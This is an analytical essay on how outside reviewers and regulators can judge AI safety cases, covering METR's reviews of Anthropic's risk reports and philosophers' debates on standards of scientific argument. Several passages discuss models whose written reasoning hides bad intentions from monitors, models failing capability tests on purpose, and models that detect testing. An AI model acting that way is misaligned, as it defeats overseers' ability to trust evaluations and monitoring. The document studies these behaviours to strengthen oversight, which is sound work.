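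A reviewer's expertise sometimes lies in knowing what to ask. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that the company had not trained its models in ways that would make their written reasoning look misleadingly innocent. A model trained that way might learn to leave its bad intentions out of the reasoning that monitors read. Anthropic first replied that it had done a negligible amount of such training. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

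Nobody could have discovered this from the report alone, and a reviewer who knew little about training would have had no reason to ask about it. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and that person's account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's.

### What METR could see and publish

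Anthropic gave METR unredacted reports, drafts of internal reviews and, for the March review, answers to more than two dozen questions. In return, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked each review for confidential information before METR published it. METR adds that Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of either of the 2026 reviews.

Anthropic did not use the veto. It asked for no changes in October or May. In March, METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so people might have noticed if a review had never appeared. Still, a reviewer who knows a company can block publication has some reason to be gentle. METR hopes to limit companies' control over future reviews to redactions.

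In a policy that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic promises to let outside reviewers publish anything except confidential information. But the policy requires a full external review only when a heavily redacted report covers models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic had concluded that its models were not that capable, so the promise probably did not apply to METR's reviews.

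The reviews led to changes. In October, METR's list shrank from six significant and 17 minor issues to three and nine, largely because Anthropic revised its report. The March list lost two significant and six minor issues for the same reason. In May, METR dropped two objections because it expected Anthropic to explain that one survey participant had never answered, and to add the word "modest". These corrections would make the description of the survey more accurate, but the survey itself would be just as weak. Four significant issues remained. METR recommends reading its original reviews, which describe the reports as it first received them.

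By August, Anthropic was saying directly that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of* (2026). The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed a lapse in its safeguards against biological weapons. The filters meant to block help with such weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access. In February, Anthropic had listed these filters among its safeguards and rated the risk they address as very low but not negligible. METR had not reviewed that part of the report.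 Even a reviewer who read it would probably have missed the problem without inspecting the systems directly, as nuclear inspectors do when they visit a plant.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report. It had not done so when thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to request one next time.

### Four companies at once

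METR negotiated different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published in May 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored the models.

None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. METR gave them notice by sending a draft a week before publication, and made small changes to improve accuracy or add information. But each company could decide which of its private information METR could disclose, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

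A company could also leave the study silently at any time before it approved the use of its private information. In one respect this is worse for the public than Anthropic's veto, because METR could tell people that it was reviewing Anthropic's reports. If a fifth company had joined the study and left, outsiders could not have known.

METR says it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. This affected the rules and how hard it argued over redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A regulator with a legal right to the information would have less need to be tactful.

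## Can standards of good argument be separated from the practice they judge?

A regulator with every document that METR saw and no need to be tactful would still have to decide what makes a safety argument good. It could write rules or ask the people who are best at making such arguments. Philosophers of science argued over a similar choice in the 1960s and 1970s, after historians had shown that great scientists often broke the rules philosophers had set for them. Their subject was scientific theories, but they worked out most of the positions a regulator could take on safety cases.

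### Scepticism, elitism and demarcationism

The philosopher Imre Lakatos distinguished three positions in *The problem of appraising scientific theories* (1978) and *Understanding Toulmin* (1978), a book review first published in 1976.

Sceptics hold that no theory is better supported than any other. In their view, beliefs change, and some have powerful backers, but there is no progress. A consistent sceptic would consider Google DeepMind's safety case no better supported than a horoscope.

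Elitists think that some theories are better than others, but that nobody can put the difference into explicit rules. On their view, experienced scientists can recognise a good theory, so an outsider has to ask them.

Demarcationists think explicit rules are possible. Lakatos, a demarcationist, compared the rules to statute law that can "direct a lay jury in passing judgment" (quoted in Forrai, *Lakatos, Reason and History*). The rules may be mistaken, and people can argue about what they mean, as with any law.

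Lakatos thought the jury had to be informed. As Forrai explains, someone who lacks the mathematics to work out a theory's consequences can't judge it, but anyone should in principle be able to learn what the jury needs to know. So a regulator could still be a lay jury if its staff had to take a statistics course, but not if they needed ten years in a laboratory to acquire a judgement they couldn't explain.

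He also wanted the jury to judge theories and ignore who had produced them. Britain's nuclear inspectors do consider the source, and decide how much of a safety case to read based on how much they trust the operator. They don't have time to read every page, and an operator's reliability is some evidence about the pages they skip.

Lakatos had experience of unaccountable judges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he vetted university teachers for political reliability during the Communist takeover of Hungary and later spent time in one of the regime's prison camps.

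### Why leave it to the practitioners?

Lakatos called Michael Polanyi, Thomas Kuhn and Stephen Toulmin elitists. Forrai thinks they would have objected to the label, because they mainly wanted to describe how science works. All three also had better arguments than the label suggests.

Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that scientists know a great deal that they can't fully state, such as how far to trust someone else's data, and that apprentices learn it by working beside people who already know it. In *The Republic of Science*, he argues that scientists coordinate by adjusting their work to one another's results, with nobody in charge. If they worked in isolation, they would soon run out of new problems worth solving. Their standards hold together in a similar way, because each scientist can judge work in neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgements connect the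 whole of science.

Polanyi had suffered from this system himself. For decades, other scientists rejected his theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces because it conflicted with what they believed about the forces between atoms. The theory turned out to be largely right. Yet in *The Potential Theory of Adsorption* (1963) he defended the authority of scientific opinion as indispensable, while calling its dangers "an unceasing menace to scientific progress". He reasoned that journals have to reject a great deal of nonsense, and he knew of no rule that would have let his theory in and kept the nonsense out.

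The philosopher Fehér points out that if outsiders could measure pure science only by its truth, and only scientists can say what is true, then outsiders can't measure it at all. Safety is different in one respect, since anyone can recognise a plane crash. But a regulator that waits for an accident to show that an AI model is dangerous may find out too late.

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn lists five standards that scientists share for choosing between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Each is imprecise, and they can conflict. Copernicus's sun-centred system was at first no more accurate than Ptolemy's, and it fitted the physics of the time worse. It was simpler in its general plan, but not in the calculations it required. Two reasonable astronomers could therefore accept all five standards and still disagree about which system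 to choose.

Kuhn thought such disagreement was useful. If all scientists followed the same precise rule, they would all abandon an old theory at once, or all ignore a new one. When some change their minds early and others late, the risk is spread. This benefit doesn't carry over well to safety cases, because if the least cautious of several reviewers can approve a dangerous model, everyone is exposed to it.

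Lakatos complained that Kuhn and Polanyi made strength of commitment matter more than truth. That seems unfair to Kuhn, who listed five criteria for judging theories. A fairer complaint would be that an outsider can learn all five criteria and still not know how to weigh them.

### Toulmin's scheme

Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) is about arguments of all kinds, including those in courts and hospitals. He thought formal logic was a poor model for most of them. In his standard example, Harry was born in Bermuda (the data), so he is presumably a British subject (the claim). The step from data to claim relies on what Toulmin called a warrant, in this case that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. If someone challenges the warrant, the speaker can cite the nationality laws as backing. The qualifier "presumably" allows for possible rebuttals, such as that both of Harry's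 parents were foreigners.

The safety case for M, the imaginary AI model, fits the same scheme:

| Toulmin's term | In M's safety case | Nearest safety-case term |
|---|---|---|
| Data | M solved 6 of 60 proxy tasks | Evidence |
| Claim | M could not carry out any of the attack plans | Claim |
| Warrant | A model that fails these tasks could not carry out any of the plans | Argument |
| Backing | The red team's record of the skills that each plan requires | Further evidence |
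| Qualifier | "Almost certainly, for the next twelve months" | Confidence and scope |
| Rebuttal | With a search tool and twenty attempts, M solves 38 | Defeater |

In the 1990s Robin Bloomfield and Peter Bishop, of the London consultancy Adelard, adapted Toulmin's scheme into a notation called claims, arguments, evidence. Tim Kelly and other engineers at the University of York developed goal structuring notation, which uses boxes and arrows to show how the evidence supports each claim. Safety engineers still use both. Today's AI safety cases therefore take their structure partly from Toulmin, whom Lakatos attacked for making laypeople powerless.

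Toulmin thought the scheme was the same in every field, but what counts as a good warrant depends on the field. Lawyers can back a warrant with a statute, while doctors need clinical experience or a trial. On this view, an outsider can see that an argument has no warrant, as Feakins and colleagues did with the cyberattack template. To find out whether a stated warrant is any good, the outsider has to ask people in the field. That is difficult in AI because the field is young. It has no equivalent of the nationality laws to back the warrant that failing sixty paper tasks means failing at a laboratory bench.

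Lakatos was attacking Toulmin's later book, *Human Understanding* (1972), in which professional forums decide whether a new idea improves on the old ones. Motterlini, in *Reconstructing Lakatos*, quotes Lakatos's verdict on such a society: "The layman is powerless, the elite self-perpetuating." Lakatos wanted clear propositions that people could criticise with deductive logic. Bloomfield and Rushby are closer to Lakatos on this point, because they require the logic of a safety case to be valid before they weigh anything else.

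The two philosophers also had more in common than the attack implies. In *Five Theories of Reasoning*, Pease and Aberdein (2011) discuss Toulmin's scheme and Lakatos's account of mathematics, which they present as overlapping theories of informal argument. In Lakatos's account, a mathematician who meets a counterexample searches the proof for the hidden assumption that the counterexample violates. A reviewer can do the same with the result of 38 out of 60, where the hidden assumption is that M's users will work as the developer's testers did.

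### Lakatos's objections to elitism

Lakatos argued that nobody can pick out an elite without already having rules. Physicists and astrologers both have respected senior members. To know which group to trust, an outsider needs explicit criteria for whose opinions tend to be good, and elitists say such criteria don't exist.

Forrai replies that people start trusting others without any criteria. Children trust their parents and teachers, who direct them to scientists. This is a good account of how individuals come to trust science, but it is less useful to a regulator, which may have to explain to a company or a judge why it listened to one group of experts. An AI regulator also has several groups to choose from. Laboratory researchers, safety engineers and survey methodologists would each have noticed different faults in the safety arguments of DeepMind and Anthropic.

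He also objected that elitists must count every change in expert opinion as progress, since experts will always say their present view is better than their last. Forrai answers that an elitist can admit that experts are fallible. The outsider follows the experts' present view, and if the experts later decide it was a mistake, the outsider accepts that too.

This removes the absurdity but leaves a practical problem. Stelling and colleagues found that some AI companies have weakened their safety commitments without clearly explaining why. A regulator whose standard is whatever leading laboratories accept can admit that the laboratories may be wrong, but it can't identify their mistakes or object to them until the laboratories change their minds.

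Finally, Lakatos pointed out that elitism gives no answer when the experts disagree. Forrai doesn't think this defeats elitism, because the outsider can wait. A scientist can leave a question open for thirty years, but a regulator reviewing a safety case can't, because waiting either blocks the model's release or lets it go ahead, depending on who has the burden of proof.

None of this refutes elitism, and Forrai doesn't claim that his replies establish elitism. He thinks Lakatos ignored such easy answers because Lakatos assumed that an objective judgement can't depend on anything local or personal, including whom one happened to trust first. That assumption is close to the view that a standard must be separable from the practice it judges.

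### Who checks the rules?

If explicit rules are possible, someone has to show that they are good. In *A Selective Survey of Theories of Scientific Method*, Nola and Sankey distinguish the theories scientists have chosen, the methods for choosing among them, and the reasons for preferring one method to another, which is where Lakatos runs into trouble.

Karl Popper, a major influence on Lakatos, started from examples. Around 1919 he was impressed that Einstein had made a prediction that could have failed, and he came to doubt Marx, Freud and Adler, whose followers found confirmation everywhere. He concluded that a scientific theory must risk being refuted. Forrai asks what would have happened if Popper had adored Marx and despised Einstein, since he might then have produced quite different rules.

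Lakatos proposed a more systematic way to test rules for judging science. Philosophers had never agreed on a general definition of good science, but he thought leading scientists had largely agreed about particular achievements for two centuries. A philosopher could therefore apply a set of rules to famous episodes and judge the rules by how often the results matched the scientists' verdicts. He thought it would be hubris to tell physicists to start again because Newton or Einstein had broken a philosopher's rule.

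The rules Lakatos wanted to test concern research programmes, which are series of theories that share the same core ideas. A programme is progressive if its theories predict novel facts and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if its supporters only patch it up after each failure. At first Lakatos counted a fact as novel only if nobody already knew it. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, so Einstein's explanation of the shift didn't count under this rule, though most physicists thought it was a triumph. Lakatos accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact can count as novel if nobody designed the programme's core to explain it.

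The amendment is sensible, since it is more impressive to explain something without setting out to. But one of the main reasons for it was that the old rule led to a conclusion scientists would have found absurd, so scientists' own judgment was used to test the rules by which the jury was supposed to judge them.

Sankey's *Lakatosian Particularism* discusses an objection by the philosopher Larry Laudan. Anyone who uses leading scientists' verdicts to find out what scientific methods are must first identify the scientists. Picking people who use scientific methods is circular, because it requires already knowing what those methods are. Forrai adds that picking scientists by citations or reputation is a form of elitism.

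Sankey compares Lakatos with Roderick Chisholm, who held that philosophers should start from obvious cases of knowledge, such as knowing that one has two hands, and beg the question against anyone who doubts them. Sankey doesn't think Lakatos can use this answer, because Chisholm was setting sceptics aside, whereas Lakatos needed an independent way to choose between rival accounts of method.

The same difficulty would arise for a regulator choosing a rubric for safety cases. Suppose it asks experienced researchers which of ten safety cases are sound, and they get three wrong because they share a blind spot. The verdicts from a rubric with the same blind spot would match theirs on all ten cases, while those from a perfect rubric would match on only seven. If the regulator chose the rubric that best matched the researchers' verdicts, it would pick the worse one.

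Lakatos gave final authority to neither the scientists nor the general rules. Motterlini reports that he wanted a "pluralistic system of authority", in which the rules and scientists' verdicts on particular cases can correct each other. Forrai calls the result a rather modest elitism. This approach would help the regulator a little. If applying a rubric gave different verdicts from the researchers' on three cases, the regulator and the researchers would at least have something specific to discuss, though Lakatos doesn't say whose view should prevail.

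### Feyerabend's dilemma

Paul Feyerabend dedicated *Against Method* (1975) to his close friend Lakatos, calling him a "Fellow-Anarchist" as a criticism. Feyerabend argued that if a philosopher wants rules that exclude no great science, the only rule left is "anything goes". Galileo, for example, won people over partly through rhetorical tricks that most rules would forbid.

Feyerabend also asked why scientists' verdicts should settle anything, since scientists naturally prefer science to astrology. Forrai thinks Lakatos had no reply to this except horror, and that Lakatos's rules can help only people who already value science. This should worry a regulator less than it worried Lakatos, because Parliament has presumably already decided that it values scientific evidence about catastrophes.

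Feyerabend's sharper criticism was about the purpose of the rules. Lakatos sometimes applied them strictly, writing that editors should refuse papers from a degenerating programme and that foundations should refuse to fund it. But a degenerating programme can recover, so strict rules could stop good science. At other times Lakatos said he was only appraising programmes, not advising anyone what to do. Feyerabend replied that rules without consequences are hardly different from anarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such rules to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest anyone, and says the problem is still open.

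One of Lakatos's own examples shows the danger of strictness. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with him, argued that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ scores were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores had risen enormously from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

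A regulator can't escape the dilemma by merely appraising, because it has to approve a safety case or refuse it. But strictness is less harmful here than in research. A research programme may stop for good if a foundation cuts off its funding, whereas a developer can run better tests and apply again if a regulator refuses M's safety case. Delay does harm too, particularly if M would have been useful in medicine, but people can usually recover from it.

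Feyerabend's warning applies more strongly to new kinds of argument. If a regulator had ruled in 2024 that every safety case must show that a model is too weak to do harm, it would now have to reject even good arguments based on monitoring and containment, which developers of stronger models need. This is a reason to let developers propose an alternative, as Britain's nuclear regulator does when an operator can show equivalent safety.

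Feyerabend did not want to leave decisions to scientists either. Benda contrasts him with Polanyi, who put expertise ahead of democracy, while Feyerabend did the reverse. Both Lakatos and Feyerabend would have let laypeople judge, but Lakatos would have given them rules to follow. Without such rules, a company would struggle to know what it had to show, and two panels of citizens might treat identical safety cases differently.

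### Laudan's alternative: test the rules by their results

Laudan thought that both sides had misunderstood what a rule of method is. In the 1980s he proposed that every such rule is a claim about means and ends. "Do x" is short for "if you want y, do x", which is true only if doing x tends to bring about y. People can therefore test a rule against the historical record by comparing researchers who wanted y and did x with those who wanted y and did something else.

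Clinical trials are a good example. Doctors who wanted to know whether a drug worked learned that many patients feel better after taking a dummy pill, so they began to give one to a comparison group. They also learned that a doctor who knows which patients received the drug can influence the results, so they began to keep this from the doctors too. The rule "use double-blind trials" rests on facts about what happens without them, so it would be a good rule even if most eminent doctors disliked it.

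This removes the need to ask an elite which past achievements were good, but someone still has to choose the end and recognise when people have achieved it. Nobody can directly check whether a theory is true, so Laudan preferred ends that people can check, such as successful prediction. For safety cases, the end is a low risk of catastrophe, and laboratory researchers have no special authority over how much risk the public should bear.

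In *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, Sankey objects that Kuhn's values have no grounding, because scientists might share values that don't lead to truth. He would instead justify rules of method as reliable means to truth. But he admits that someone still has to judge which rules are relevant to a case and how much each one counts. This is the same difficulty as Kuhn's, and knowing each rule's track record would reduce it but not remove it.

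### Worrall's reply: some principles stay fixed

John Worrall, a former student of Lakatos, thought Laudan had allowed too much to change. If scientists can revise every standard, they need some standard for deciding whether a revision is an improvement. If they use the new standard, any change can count as an improvement. The ancient Greek sceptics had argued similarly that people can't settle a dispute about standards without an agreed standard, since the standard is what they disagree about.

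Worrall therefore defended a small fixed core. As Motterlini reports, it includes deductive logic and some intuitive rules for weighing evidence, especially that a theory deserves extra credit for successful predictions. Worrall agreed that scientists had learned to run double-blind trials, but said that the underlying principle, that a good test rules out plausible rival explanations, had not changed. Doctors had discovered that their own expectations could affect results, which gave them another explanation to rule out.

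Laudan could answer that a principle this general is no practical guide. No doctor could have worked out the double-blind trial from "rule out plausible rivals" without knowing that expectations can affect results. Worrall can reply that Laudan also relies on a fixed principle. To infer anything from a track record, Laudan has to assume that methods which have worked better than their rivals will probably continue to do so, and he can't establish that from the track record without arguing in a circle.

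Worrall has to show that the core has stayed the same, which is partly a historical question. Lakatos wavered on it. Motterlini quotes a letter he wrote to Feyerabend in January 1974, weeks before he died. Lakatos had planned to argue that standards changed in the seventeenth century, but Worrall and Zahar had persuaded him that the new standards already existed by the end of the sixteenth, and another colleague had insisted that they existed in Ptolemy's day. He wrote that Feyerabend had now converted him back.

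A regulator doesn't need to settle this dispute. "Rule out plausible rivals" is a good rule for M's safety case whether the rule is timeless or has only worked very well so far. M's low score could mean that M lacks the skill, that the developer prompted it badly, or that M deliberately failed. Any intelligent person can see why the developer should exclude the last two, but someone has to know that models can fail tests on purpose before anyone will think to ask whether M did.

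### How separable is each position?

The table compares the positions on the four questions about separability. It omits sceptics because they offer no standard to assess, and Feyerabend for nearly the same reason.

| Position | Where does the standard come from? | Can outsiders understand it? | Can outsiders apply it? | Can anyone validate it without practitioners' verdicts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
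| Polanyi | A tradition that scientists pass on | Only in part | No, without an apprenticeship | No |
| Kuhn | Values that scientists share | Yes | Roughly, but weighing the values takes training | He offers no way to |
| Toulmin | The field concerned | Yes, though the warrants take study | They can find missing steps, but not judge every warrant | Rarely, since the field decides which warrants are good |
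| Lakatos | Philosophers' study of past science | Yes | Yes, with study, but often only in hindsight | Only in part |
| Laudan | Anywhere | Yes, once someone states the end | It depends on the rule | Yes, if there is a record of results |
| Worrall | General principles of reasoning | Yes | Only with facts from the field | Yes, if the principles need no further support |

No position clearly allows standards of argument to be both applied and validated independently of the practice they judge. Laudan comes closest, because he can justify a rule by its results, whoever proposed it. On his view, regulators could adopt the laboratories' own elicitation methods, provided somebody checked how well they work.

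Worrall's position suggests dividing the work between regulators and practitioners. The principle that a developer must rule out other explanations for its evidence isn't specific to the AI industry, and a regulator can enforce it. The list of explanations has to come largely from people who know how models behave. METR had such a list when it asked Anthropic about training that might have made the reasoning of Anthropic's models look misleadingly innocent. The regulator would depend on practitioners to raise doubts, but not to decide whether the developer had answered all of them. This is a much weaker dependence than Polanyi had in mind, though the regulator would still need help when an answer is technical.

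### Testing rules without a long record of accidents

Applying Laudan's method to AI safety would require comparing the accident records of developers who followed a rule with those of developers who ignored it. There is hardly any record of the AI accidents that matter most, and if enough catastrophes occurred to make the comparison possible, the regulator would have failed.

A rule for safety cases usually also has a more immediate purpose, and evidence of how well it serves that purpose can accumulate quickly. One such rule is that a developer should train a model on worked demonstrations before concluding that it lacks a skill. Its immediate purpose is to avoid overlooking skills the model has. Suppose developers declare forty models incapable of some harmless task, twenty after such training and twenty after prompting alone. Other testers then spend six months trying to get the models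 to do it, and succeed with two models from the trained group and nine from the other. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. This test does not depend on expert opinion of the rule, because anyone can see that a model has done the task.

The result would be about missed skills, not catastrophes. Experts in biological weapons or computer security would have to supply what Toulmin calls a warrant to connect the two. Even so, the regulator would have to take less on trust.

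AI also changes faster than medicine. A test that worked well on forty models from 2024 may fail on a model that can detect when it is being tested, so Laudan's assumption that successful methods will go on succeeding is less secure for AI. When models change in a way that could affect how well a rule works, a regulator would have to stop relying on the rule's past record and ask for new results.

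Some methods have no natural track record. If a developer looks for hidden goals in a model and finds none, nobody may ever learn whether there were any. Researchers can create an artificial record by training some models to have hidden goals, mixing them with ordinary models, and counting how many the developer's method identifies. If it identifies only three out of twenty, the regulator has good reason to give little weight to a report that the method found no hidden goals. Even if it identifies nineteen, the developer still has to explain why planted goals would be as hard to find as goals that arose on their own.

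## Does the failure to define science count against a checklist for safety cases?

Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to state criteria that separate science from non-science, a problem called demarcation, and none of their criteria has won general agreement. This might discourage a regulator who hopes to write down what makes a safety case acceptable. Philosophers had many examples of science to study, while there are hardly any safety cases for AI, so a few officials may do no better. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the regulator wants the checklist to do.

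### Popper's criterion

Popper thought that explicit rules were possible, and Lakatos followed him in this. Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. He relied on the logical point that a single metal that shrinks when heated would refute the claim that all metals expand when heated, while no number of expanding metals can prove it.

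In *The Demarcation Problem*, Pigliucci retells Popper's story of a 1919 conversation with the psychologist Alfred Adler. Popper described a child whose case he expected Adler's theory of inferiority feelings to have trouble explaining. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler's experience was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold. He meant that a theory that can explain any case gains no support from explaining one more.

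The falsifiability criterion excludes too much. "Atoms exist" is not falsifiable, because a failed search can't rule out atoms somewhere people haven't looked. Scientists also keep theories that seem to have failed. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that astronomers had predicted with Newton's mechanics, they kept the mechanics, looked for an unknown planet, and found Neptune.

Popper's falsifiability rule also counts too much as science. The theory that the Earth is flat passes because it is falsifiable, even though it is false. Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, lists astrologers, faith healers and people who look for Bigfoot among those who would count as scientists under the rule, as long as they can name some observation that would change their minds.

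Claims about M, the imaginary AI model, show the same problem. "No user can get M to correct a laboratory protocol" is falsifiable, since one success would refute it. "Some user will eventually get M to do it" is not, because however many attempts fail, a later one might succeed. By Popper's criterion the reassuring claim is scientific and the warning isn't, but that gives a regulator no reason to believe the reassuring one.

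### Laudan's argument

Laudan thought that philosophers should give up looking for a criterion. His argument has six premises:

1. A criterion has to agree with most people's judgement of the clear cases. A definition of science that left out physics would be a failure.
2. It has to pick out a difference in how well founded the beliefs are. Scientists may earn more than other people, but that doesn't matter here.
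3. It has to be precise enough for people to tell whether a theory meets it.
4. It has to state conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. With only necessary conditions, people could rule theories out but never in. With only sufficient conditions, they could rule theories in but never out.
5. No criterion that anyone has proposed meets these demands.
6. The activities that people call science differ so much in how well founded they are that there is probably no criterion to find.

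Laudan supports the fifth premise with history. Aristotle and Newton thought scientific knowledge was certain, but by the middle of the nineteenth century most thinkers accepted that any theory might need correcting. Philosophers then looked for a special scientific method. They couldn't agree on what it was, and rules such as "avoid ad hoc hypotheses" were too vague for anyone to tell when a scientist had broken them. Being well tested doesn't separate science from other things either. Laudan points out, for example, that there is convincing evidence in carpentry that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint, while parts of cosmology are highly speculative.

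The sixth premise is less secure, and Laudan admitted he couldn't prove that nobody will ever find a criterion. He also thought searching for one did harm, because people use the label "unscientific" as a weapon. He advised asking whether a belief is well founded instead of whether it is scientific.

### A judge's checklist

The dispute had practical consequences in Arkansas. In 1981 the state passed a law requiring schools that taught evolution to give "balanced treatment" to creation science, including a worldwide flood and a recent origin of the Earth. The American Civil Liberties Union helped local religious leaders and others challenge the law. Judge William Overton of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas struck it down in January 1982 as an unconstitutional advancement of religion (*McLean v. Arkansas Bd. of Ed*, 1982).

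Overton's ruling includes a checklist. He wrote that science is guided by natural law, explains things by natural law, is testable against the world, reaches only tentative conclusions, and is falsifiable. He found that creation science failed on all these points.

The list came mainly from the testimony of the philosopher Michael Ruse. Ruse (2021) recalls in *The Arkansas Creationism Trial Forty Years On* that the lawyers had been reluctant to call a philosopher. But creationists had been reading Kuhn, and argued that evolution and creation science were rival paradigms that evidence alone could not decide between. The lawyers therefore wanted someone to answer Kuhn's ideas with Popper's.

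Laudan thought the verdict was probably right but the reasoning was terrible. Creationists make many testable claims, such as that the Earth is about 10,000 years old, and scientists have tested them and found them false. Calling the claims untestable gives up the best objection to them. Being tentative is a quality of people, not theories, and creationists had revised some of their views. Scientists also often establish that something happens before they know a law that explains it. Laudan wanted the court to ask which theory had the stronger evidence.

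Ruse replied that the US Constitution forbids schools to teach religion but does not forbid them to teach bad science, so Laudan's question would not have settled the case. He also argued that whether a claim is falsifiable depends on how its supporters treat it. For example, a ship's masts come into view before its hull, which is evidence against a flat Earth. If believers dismiss all such evidence as an optical illusion, nothing can refute them. The Creation Research Society required its members to affirm that the Bible was historically and scientifically true throughout.

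Ruse never claimed to have a strict definition of science. *Creation-Science is Not Science* (Ruse, 1982) says that no set of necessary and sufficient characteristics picks out everything that people have called science, and that some subjects, perhaps including Freudian psychoanalysis, are borderline. Overton nevertheless called the five features "essential", which invited Laudan's attack.

*Creationism on Trial*, an essay from almost twenty years later, offers another defense of Overton. It argues that he needed his list for only one of his three grounds for striking down the law, and that even there, showing that creation science was bad science would have been enough. The essay suggests that Overton meant his list to describe either well-established science or good scientific practice.

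The second reading fits the ruling better. One of the state's witnesses, Chandra Wickramasinghe, believed that comets had brought life to Earth. Overton wrote that scientists did not generally accept this theory, but that it had the essential characteristics of science. So a theory could pass Overton's list without much evidence in its favour.

Ruse's point about how people treat their claims also applies to safety cases. Suppose M's developer writes that a score of 20 out of 60 would refute its claim that M lacks the skill. An outside tester gets 38, and the developer attributes the score to the search tool. Another tester gets 35 without the tool, and the developer blames the number of attempts. The claim is falsifiable in principle, but no result will persuade this developer that it is false. Reviewers can notice this only if they keep a record of what the developer said before each test.

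### A useful concept without a definition

*Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem* (Bárdos and Tuboly, 2025) says that Laudan's criticism put demarcation out of fashion for decades. Philosophers who returned to it have mostly rejected his fourth premise. People can use a concept without necessary and sufficient conditions. Nobody can state how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* suggests that science may be definable only by family resemblance, meaning that its branches, like relatives, share overlapping features but no single feature common to all.

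Pigliucci argues that a fuzzy boundary can still be useful. He notes that Popper and Kuhn had very different criteria but largely agreed on which subjects were science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) likewise finds much more agreement about particular cases than about general criteria.

This is a good answer to Laudan, but it is less reassuring to a regulator. Polanyi would have expected people to agree about cases without agreeing about criteria if they recognise good science through training that they can't put into words. An outsider without that training couldn't use such a concept with much confidence.

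In *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience*, Hansson (2025) thinks that the word "demarcation" has misled philosophers. In 1897 a British officer, Henry McMahon, proposed using "delimitation" for fixing a border on paper and "demarcation" for marking it on the ground. Once there are posts in the ground, anyone can see which country they are in. Philosophers who talk about demarcating science therefore tend to assume that anyone could apply the resulting criterion.

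Hansson compares identifying pseudoscience to diagnosing disease. Most people know what a bacterial disease is, but even a specialist can have trouble deciding whether a particular patient has one. He would leave the definition of pseudoscience to philosophers and the diagnosis of particular cases to experts in the relevant science. Similarly, a regulator could write an excellent definition of adequate elicitation that its staff fully understood, but they might still be unable to tell whether M's developer had achieved it.

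### A proper safety case and a well-supported one

"Is this a proper safety case?" is much like "Is this science?", since both are about whether something belongs to a category. "Does this safety case support its conclusion?" is the kind of question Laudan recommended. A document can do well on one of these questions about safety cases and badly on the other.

Suppose M's developer hires experienced safety engineers to write its case. They define every term, connect every claim to its evidence with an argument, list the hazards, and answer twenty defeaters. But the staff who tested M used clumsy prompts, and nobody checked whether better prompts would have raised the score. The document has every part a safety case should have, but its main claim is badly supported.

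Suppose that another company writes half a page about a small program that plays chess. The company trained it only on records of games, and it can output only legal moves. The company concludes that nobody could use it to make a biological weapon. The half page has no hazard log, diagram or stated level of confidence, but its argument is excellent.

Some of Laudan's premises don't carry over to safety cases. His first is that a criterion must agree with existing judgements. But he noted that Plato and Aristotle could define science more or less as they liked, because there were few developed sciences that their definitions had to fit. Safety cases for frontier AI are at a similar stage, so a regulator can stipulate what they must contain.

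The fourth premise also matters less. Laudan wanted to classify theories as science or not science, which requires conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. A regulator can use a condition that is only necessary. For example, if every acceptable safety case must define the harm it addresses, the regulator can return any case that doesn't, without having to approve every case that does.

The second premise still applies, so each item on the checklist must bear on how well founded the conclusion is. Otherwise the regulator is only enforcing a house style. Laudan's argument therefore counts heavily against a checklist used to certify any document that satisfies it, but hardly at all against a list of reasons to send a document back.

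### Should a regulator check the form first?

Most checks of form take only careful reading, and they save experts from spending weeks on a document whose main claim could mean three different things. A developer with a sound argument can usually supply a missing definition in a few days, so a wrong rejection does little harm. The outside engineers who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case thought they might have returned it early on such grounds if they had been in closer contact with the company.

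The main objection is that people will mistake a pass for approval. Suppose a regulator receives 100 safety cases, 30 of them well supported. The check of form passes 25 of those 30 and 35 of the other 70. A safety case that passes has a 42% chance of being well supported, compared with 30% before the check. Once consultants have taught every company how to pass, the chance falls back to 30%, but a company could still tell the public that its safety case had passed the regulator's first stage.

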